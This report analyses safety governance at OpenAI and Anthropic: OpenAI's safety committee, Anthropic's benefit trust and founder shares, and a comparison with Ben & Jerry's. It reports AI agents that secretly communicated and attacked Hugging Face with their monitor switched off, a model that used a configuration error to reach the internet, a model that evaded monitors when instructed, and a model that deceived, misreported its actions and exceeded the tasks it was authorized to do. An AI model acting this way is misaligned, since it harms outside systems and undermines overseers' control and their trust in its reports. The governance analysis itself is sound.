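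OpenAI's directors balance profit against the public benefit on most questions, as in any public benefit corporation, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would be expensive would violate the company's charter.

The SSC belongs to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired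 the committee since before the reorganization.

The committee began with much less independence. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements with the states largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give notice before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice of a model's release. The memorandum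 gives the attorney general no veto, so an attorney general who objected to one of these changes would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

One term requires the company to follow the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company.

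### How a model gets from testing to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development.

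The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews those safeguards. OpenAI says the group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the SSC can intervene.

GPT-6 Astra was the hardest case so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Further tests showed that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating, and judged the model's new safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

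OpenAI had some good evidence for this judgment. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

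But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether better behavior in tests made up for being less able to notice bad behavior later. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the company had a large financial interest in deciding that it did.

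Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions the SSC. The committee may have examined the evidence and agreed with management. If so, the public could have learned much more about its independence from a short statement of its reasons than from a description of its legal powers.

OpenAI did warn customers before the launch that its monitoring could interrupt legitimate work. A ChatGPT user might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task running through the API would stop. A bank could prepare by having employees ready to finish interrupted tasks, but it couldn't know how often it would need them.

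### The delays that Kolter described

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell Fortune whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, when he had to testify in Musk's lawsuit, he said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for information before a final review had also delayed a model on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

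This is the best public evidence that the committee does substantive work. His mention of a final review suggests that it normally reviews models before release, without waiting for a complaint. Asking for more data may also be an effective way to slow a launch, because managers can comply without admitting they were wrong.

It is much less clear how severely the committee's authority has been tested. The public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay might cost OpenAI very little, while three months could let a competitor take many of its customers. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything that would cost the company much money.

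Customers would also benefit from knowing more. Even knowing how long the committee's reviews usually take would help them plan for a delayed model release.

### What the July 2026 attack revealed

The committee's main stated power is over releases, but OpenAI's most serious known failure happened before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in tests of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

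OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the attack. In May, a team noticed that agents were exchanging messages but did not understand how important this was. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The software that monitors agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and realized this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

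OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody had, its approval right was useless, because the committee could not object to a decision it didn't know about. Part-time directors can't approve every test, but they could require staff to stop a test whenever agents escape their isolation and to tell the committee at once.

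The memorandum does not make clear whether the committee could have ordered a halt itself. It gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which should include testing, but the strongest measure it names is halting a release. The contract between the Foundation and the company may settle whether the committee can also stop a training run or an internal test, but OpenAI has not published it. That power is important if, as Christiano fears, developers could lose control of systems they have not released.

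Not For Private Gain says the attack casts doubt on whether OpenAI considers only its mission in safety decisions. The evidence for this is limited, because staff who cared only about the mission could also have misread the warnings, and none of the published details show anyone choosing profit over safety. They do show poor monitoring and a failure to take the warnings seriously enough. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in 2026, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

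California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such a lawsuit may make OpenAI more careful and can bring internal documents to light, but it comes after the harm, and the committee is supposed to act before harm occurs.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It strengthened the isolation of its test systems and expanded its monitoring. But on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed this in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control system that can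 stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI reacted much more decisively in September than in June. Halting its most advanced work for 11 days must have been expensive, so its managers are evidently willing to accept some costs for safety. The public accounts describe these pauses as the company's decisions and don't reveal whether the SSC asked for any of them.

### Who decided against GPT-6.1 Astra?

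On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Ray (2026) reported the decision that evening in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of its actions, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press why the company withheld the model. Both this report and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attribute the decision to OpenAI. Neither credits the SSC, though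 the committee could have pressed for the decision in private.

The episode shows that OpenAI's managers will sometimes cancel a nearly finished product, but it was not a hard test of whether they would put safety ahead of profit. Businesses don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing this one. The company had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two more models the previous week. A spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

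A harder case would be a model that customers liked and that was dangerous mainly to other people. GPT-6 Astra, which was exceptionally good at hacking, was closer to that. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks, added safeguards and then released it.

The cancellation was also fairly easy on customers, who kept the existing models and lost only an upgrade they had not started using.

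### Directors with two jobs

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez, the CEO of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the CEO of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers. The banks would suffer if an OpenAI model failed badly, but they may also want better models sooner.

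On paper, the overlap between the two boards should matter least for safety, because directors on either board must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. But it can be hard to tell which questions are about safety. A launch date, a military contract or the monitoring budget could count as a business matter, in which case directors are allowed to consider profit. Directors who spend most of their time on the company's board may be more inclined to see such questions as business.

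One advantage of having directors serve on both boards is that they know what the company is planning, whereas a completely separate board might depend on summaries from management. The memorandum is meant to give the SSC's chair the same knowledge without a vote in the company. It also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may help these directors recognize conflicts of interest, but the conflicts will remain as long as they hold both positions.

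The Foundation also gains from OpenAI's profits. Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's stake at almost $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The directors don't get this money, which is for charity, but they could still be tempted to approve a risky model because its success would pay for medical research. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this deal might bias the SSC toward speed.

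OpenAI partly answered the criticism of its boards by appointing Paul Christiano in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment came before the states' late-October deadline for adding a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. If the committee's four earlier members have all stayed, two of its five members are now outside the company's board.

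Christiano also brings the SSC expertise that few directors have. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He remains a government adviser but will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all of the government's model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise.

Christiano joined the SSC despite concerns about OpenAI's safety, writing that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other committee members took the problem seriously, but thought outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the evidence that the SSC is effective is still thin, because it consists mainly of Kolter's testimony.

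### Staff and secrecy

Even an expert committee needs people to examine test results, question researchers and check whether the company has kept its promises. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive, although it had hired several people to run its grant programs.

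Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit added to these concerns. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, which the SSC does not need to do itself. But if the company both does the safety work and chooses what the committee sees, the committee will struggle to notice what is missing.

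The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to employees, technology and other resources free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for full-time analysts who report only to the committee. If the committee has none, the Foundation's directors either have not asked for them or have not thought them necessary.

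Not For Private Gain was written without access to the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, so at least one outsider can check it. The public cannot tell whether the committee must approve every major release or merely has a chance to object. The public also does not know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

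OpenAI has good reason to keep some of the committee's work secret, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help criminals. That does not justify hiding the list of decisions that need approval. Publishing it would make it harder for managers to treat a safety question as an ordinary business decision.

The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first one by September 2026, but the campaign Not For Private Gain expected it soon because the reorganization was almost a year old. The campaign asked OpenAI to disclose when the SSC had used its powers, what resources it had and what it had known before the July attack. The memorandum does not require that much detail, so OpenAI could comply with a report that barely mentions the committee.

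### Two sets of safety rules

The SSC's job would be easier if OpenAI had clear, current rules for judging a model. The company last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026 the framework still described the old corporate structure and omitted the SSC's power to stop a model that was within the risk limits.

A more serious omission was the safeguards for Critical models, which OpenAI had planned to add in an update before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before OpenAI had made the update. The company then designed the safeguards while preparing the model for release, so neither the SSC nor anyone else had an agreed standard for judging whether they were good enough.

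In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Breaking these rules can lead to penalties under California's law. Not For Private Gain calls the document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases outside the company, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. It also makes outside testing optional and omits the older commitment to stop further development when a model becomes Critical.

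The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, aims only to meet "baseline legal requirements". In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) anticipated the criticism that it was weakening its promises, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes further than the law. This answer is partly reasonable, since many companies avoid turning voluntary promises into legal obligations, and the pauses in August suggest that OpenAI still took the older framework seriously. But its strictest promises are now the ones it can most easily change, and during the July attack it failed to monitor the kind of internal testing that the legal document largely leaves out.

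In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. At the end of September it published guidelines for safer training and said it was still working on a framework to formalize such practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November it agreed to let four outside groups assess its safety work from inside the company. The SSC could speed up the rewriting by refusing to approve another Critical model until the new rules are ready. The demand would be costly, but customers would know about it in advance.

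### What a share listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September Altman said the listing would not happen that year, partly because of the work still needed on safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation could still choose the company's directors through its Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

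Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company and make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of the remaining shares instead of 90%, again assuming one vote per share. Even that would be difficult against the Foundation's wishes. Public investors would more likely exert influence through the share price, since a fall after a delayed release would also reduce the value of employees' shares and the Foundation's stake.

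A stock market listing could also make the committee easier to judge. Anthropic had to explain its Long-Term Benefit Trust in a prospectus, and OpenAI's investors would probably demand a similar explanation of who can stop a product and on what grounds.

The Foundation could lose control most directly by surrendering its Class N shares. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board. Surrendering the shares would change who controls the company, so the attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice and could then try to stop the directors in court.

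## Who controls Anthropic when safety and profit conflict?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose most of the company's directors and must act through them if they object to a product. The trustees cannot halt a release themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Anthropic's seven founders control most other shareholder votes, so a dispute about safety could set the founders against the trustees.

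### The trust's original design

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for legal weaknesses and turned the committee into a trust with five voting trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. It is a purpose trust, so it serves the same public benefit purpose as Anthropic rather than managing property for particular people, as most trusts do.

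Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust today. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of some hospitals do, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly decide whether to keep them. Before filling a seat, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, who can argue against a candidate but have no veto.

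At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best when it has few people to consult, and a slow start would leave time to correct mistakes.

The designers also wanted a way to correct the trust. They expected the trustees and either the directors or the shareholders to agree to most changes. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe". Morley and colleagues wrote that it protected shareholders against the trustees, and described the whole arrangement as "a kind of modest experiment".

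### The majority that lasted a month

By 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four of them. In April 2026 the directors it had chosen became a majority for the first time. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty in early October and counts three trust directors on the board: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Other shareholders had elected the remaining three: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, then, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of his sister and Razavi.

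The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, and the vacancy is not known to have changed the outcome of any vote. Still, the trust's main power is to choose directors, and the trustees were slow to use that power when a majority depended on it.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rebuilt its share structure for the stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is the main account of the founders' new powers. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) also covers the shares for employees.

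| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but together only 49.9% on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
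| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The trust elects four directors with its Class T share. Classes A and F vote together on the other three, and because Class F always has 50.1% of that vote, the founders can choose all three even if every other shareholder votes against their choices. Anthropic's leaders had not held extra votes before, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted while the company was still planning the change.

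Dario Amodei shares control of the Class F share with the other six founders. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, and decisions normally need a majority of four. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A shareholders. In its prospectus, the company called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so public shareholders may rarely get to decide how the Class F votes are cast.

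The founders keep their 50.1% even if the company sells new shares or they give their own away. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg notes that they could donate 98% and keep the same say over the Class F share. This removes one reason to hold on to their wealth, but it also means they could control a company in which they owned very little.

The founders begin to lose control once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days in a row. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company takes back Founder LLC's share without payment after a further 450 days, or about a year and a half in total. The trust, whose share has no end date, would still elect the majority of directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the other three.

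The trust's power also affects which stock exchange rules Anthropic must follow. Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" because one body can elect most of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarizes a CNBC report. Controlled companies are exempt from some of Nasdaq's requirements for independent directors, but Anthropic plans to use the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, which will include at least one non-independent director. Its audit and pay committees have only independent directors. The exemption probably makes little difference to who sits on the board, because the trustees and the founders can fill all seven seats between them anyway.

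### Who can change or end the trust?

The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has separate amendment rules, so an ordinary shareholder vote is not enough to remove the trust's powers. However, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees can vote on such decisions through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

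Some press reports instead put the required majority at 85% of shareholders' votes. Both accounts could be right, since one gives the size of a majority and the other identifies who might supply it. Under an 85% rule, the support the founders would need from other shareholders would depend heavily on which votes counted. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* article on insiders' shares, each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings of Class A. If the Class F share counted, the founders would begin with about 61% and need about 61% of the remaining votes. If only Class A counted, they would begin with about 22% and need about 81% of the rest. Votes from Class E would change both results.

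The best reading is that the founders cannot end the trust alone but can with enough support from employees, and that public investors cannot end it without the founders. The directors no longer have the role they had under the 2023 rules, which let them agree to changes with the trustees only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic's earlier documents left even more room for doubt. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a LessWrong post based on the charter, was adapted from one suggesting that the trust might be powerless, but it came close to the opposite view. It found that Anthropic could not disempower the trust while the Class T stock existed, and that the stock would exist until the trust decided to convert it. In October 2026, loops also found no override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic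 had not published. For three years, outsiders who read about the trustees' power could not find out exactly what vote would end it.

Giving employees a role in the override is risky, because OpenAI's staff did more than anyone to defeat its board in 2023. A long delay could also lower the value of Anthropic employees' shares. But thezvi explains that Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. The employees with the most Class E votes will have given up the most money, so a higher share price may be less likely to sway them. They may also be unusually loyal to the founders, who have made the same kind of pledge.

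Whether the override is a flaw depends on whether one worries more about bad trustees or commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter defend such rules as protection against guardians who use their power badly. But the override also lets a determined group of insiders remove the trustees' power during a dispute in which the trustees need it. Class E expires along with Class F, so the founders and employees will eventually lose the ability to override the trustees at the same time.

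### When the trustees object to a release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Management thinks the safeguards are adequate and wants to release the model next week, but the trustees want three more months of testing. The table lists the steps each side could lawfully take, with rough estimates of how long each step would take.

| Who acts | Step | Time needed | What could block it |
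|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Ask for the test results and argue for a delay | Days | The company may withhold some information and need not take the advice |
| Management | Release the model | Hours | An order from the board |
| Directors | Order a delay | A day or two | A tied vote, or trust-elected directors who side with management |
| Trustees | Replace directors who won't order a delay | Days to remove them, perhaps months to replace them | Disagreement among the trustees, or a lack of candidates |
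| Directors | Dismiss the chief executive | One meeting | Mass resignations, or the lack of a successor |
| Founders and employees | Vote to change the trust | Probably weeks | Too few votes |
| Shareholders | Sue the directors or the trustees | Weeks for an emergency ruling, much longer for a final one | Minimum shareholdings, and the law's protection for careful decisions |

Management can act fastest. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to leave the decision on such a release to the board. If there is none, the trustees might learn of the launch only afterward. The directors could still order the company to withdraw the model, but by then criminals might have used it for a week and customers might have begun to rely on it.

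If the trustees hear about the danger in time, they need four votes on a full board to get a delay. The four directors they chose could provide those votes, but they don't have to. Directors must look at the evidence, so none can lawfully promise the trustees to vote for a delay whatever the tests show. A director who studied the tests, thought the danger serious and voted for a delay would be well protected in court.

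If one of the trust's four seats were vacant, a vote that split the trust's directors from the others would be tied 3–3. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei could have broken that tie in favor of his own release. If he kept that right in the new charter, the trustees would need every seat filled before a dispute began.

For the same reason, the trustees could weaken their position by removing a director who disagreed with them. If two of their four directors sided with management and the trustees dismissed both, they would have two supporters against the three directors the founders had elected, and would lose the vote until they found replacements. Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months, so trustees who expect disputes would be wise to keep a list of people ready to serve. Their choice may also be limited, because loops found references in the charter to a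 voting agreement that Anthropic had not published.

The founders cannot quickly remove the trust's directors, because only the trust can do so without cause. Adding board seats would apparently not help, because Libnanews describes the trust's directors as a majority of all authorized seats. The founders' best formal response is to seek employees' votes to change the trust. In a listed company, this would involve preparing documents, informing shareholders and holding a vote. If the directors had ordered a delay, the model would stay on hold in the meantime.

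The trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but directors they elected could. In 2023, Anthropic's general counsel assured customers that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic, which was easier to say when the trust was far from having a board majority. Today four directors chosen by the trust could legally dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could not reverse that with an ordinary vote. The directors would still need a successor the staff would accept, which OpenAI's board did not have, and six other founders might leave with Amodei.

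The courts would probably matter less. Shareholders with a large enough stake could sue the directors for giving too little weight to profit or to the public benefit. The trustees probably couldn't, because their one share falls far short of the minimum. Under the trust agreement, Anthropic can sue to make the trustees follow the trust's purpose, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Both could lose money if a release is delayed, and the agreement gives no similar right to members of the public who might be harmed by a release.

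Everyone involved would be under financial pressure, because a delay would cut Anthropic's income but not its cloud computing bills. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of this. It must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion even if it doesn't use all the computers. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily survive three months without one new product. The startup in Weiss's example, which had to release an unsafe product or close, was in a much weaker position.

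The trustees are therefore most likely to succeed if they want a short delay, hear about the release early and have all four directors in place. The testing might be over before the founders could organize a vote to change the trust. A permanent ban on a valuable model would be much harder to maintain, because the founders and employees would have time and a strong reason to remove the trustees' power.

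### How independent are the trustees?

The trustees are appointed more independently than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Neither Anthropic's managers nor ordinary shareholders can vote a trustee out. The company chose the first five trustees, and Frazier thinks the founders' role in this could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Only Shah remains of the original five, so the founders now have less direct influence over who serves. The arrangement still relies on the trustees' character, because they pick their own successors and the public has no say.

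The trustees also have less to gain from profit than OpenAI's overseers. They own no shares, and the trust's stock pays nothing, while the OpenAI Foundation's charitable work depends on the value of its stake in OpenAI. But Anthropic's directors, not its trustees, would vote on a release, and directors may own shares. Hastings, the lead independent director, owns 9,410 shares. A charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the listing, and Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million. Hastings could not keep the fund's profits, and both men are rich enough that these sums may not sway them, but the directors still do not meet the strict test of having nothing to gain.

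The trustees have fairly good access to information once they know what to ask for. Morley and colleagues write that trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid work whose burden would clearly far outweigh its benefit. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. As examples, loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares, but not ordinary product launches. An earlier charter gave the trust only five days' notice of a sale of half the votes, which is little time to understand a complicated deal.

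The trustees also need to be able to understand the information they receive. In late October the trust had four members and one empty seat. The members were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a member. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

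This criticism is stronger for some decisions than for others. Bernanke has managed a crisis in which risks taken by private companies threatened everyone else, and Fontaine should be able to judge how a hostile government might use a model. The trustees can also choose sensible directors without having had technical careers. But to decide whether test results justify overruling Anthropic's own researchers, they would need help from a technical expert who doesn't report to those researchers. METR's staff, who now have access inside Anthropic, could provide it.

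The trust's greatest weakness is that its trustees cannot act on their own. They must persuade or replace Anthropic's directors, who, unlike OpenAI's, must balance safety against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's committee can act by itself and has asked for two delays, according to its chair, while Anthropic's trustees are not publicly known to have obtained any. Anthropic created the trust mainly for extreme events, so the trustees may have had no reason to act, but the public cannot tell whether they would act if needed.

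Anthropic's trustees are therefore more independent of their company and its profits than OpenAI's overseers are, but they have less direct power to stop their company or shape its decisions.

### What customers and investors can foresee

The structure makes control of Anthropic easy to predict, at least while the founders stay together. A bank that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, can be fairly sure that impatient investors will not replace the board or force a sale. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger, a takeover bid or the removal of directors more difficult. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that buying stock or a subscription gives people little say in the rules for Claude.

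Anthropic warned public investors before they bought shares that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if this hurt the value of their shares in the near term. It did not tell them how often this would happen. The founders may well choose caution, as they did when they refused the Defense Department's terms, and if they do, outside shareholders could not overrule them. But thezvi read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research.

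The arrangement gives the founders the most certainty. They know that no outsider can buy control, that they can fill three seats on the board, and that they have a way to overrule the trustees if enough employees agree. The trustees have less certainty because they cannot know whether those employees would support them.

Customers can foresee much less about releases. They know who elects the directors, but not whether a launch needs board approval or what happens if the trustees object. They can look for the company's testing rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a bank planning to adopt the next Claude model also needs to know who can delay it and for how long. Anthropic could publish a list of the decisions that must go to the board and a fixed period for the trustees to review them, which would answer both questions without weakening the trust.

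## What happened at other companies controlled in the name of a mission?

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic was wise to include a way of overruling its trustees, and their main evidence is the history of Ben & Jerry's. In 2000, the ice cream maker got a board that could put the company's social mission above its owner's wishes.

### The fear that guardians will do too much

Fried and Reiter worry about mission guardians who choose their own successors and can sacrifice profit to a mission that conflicts sharply with it. Their definition also requires the company to have outside investors whom the guardians can override. They know of only three companies that fit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia, Mozilla and Bosch, which have owners with a mission but no such investors.

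A company that installs guardians assumes they will represent society better than directors chosen by investors. Fried and Reiter doubt this, calling guardians "agents without principals". Society cannot vote out a guardian who misjudges its interests the way investors can vote out a director who loses their money. A company also cannot pay guardians according to their results, because benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit.

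Most critics fear that such guardians may give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter think that people who answer to nobody may also act rashly. In the worst outcome, which they call "double trouble," guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the business. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought it the next year. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-seat board on which it filled only two seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

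The board had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and for the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark, including a license, that it reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported. The agreement listed 11 social priorities, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone used on dairy cows. The mission could evolve but had to stay consistent with the company's past. The charter described the mission as nonpartisan.

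Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for two decades. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would devastate the local economy.

### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board, then chaired by the activist Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger could not legally stop selling in the settlements, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on where they live.

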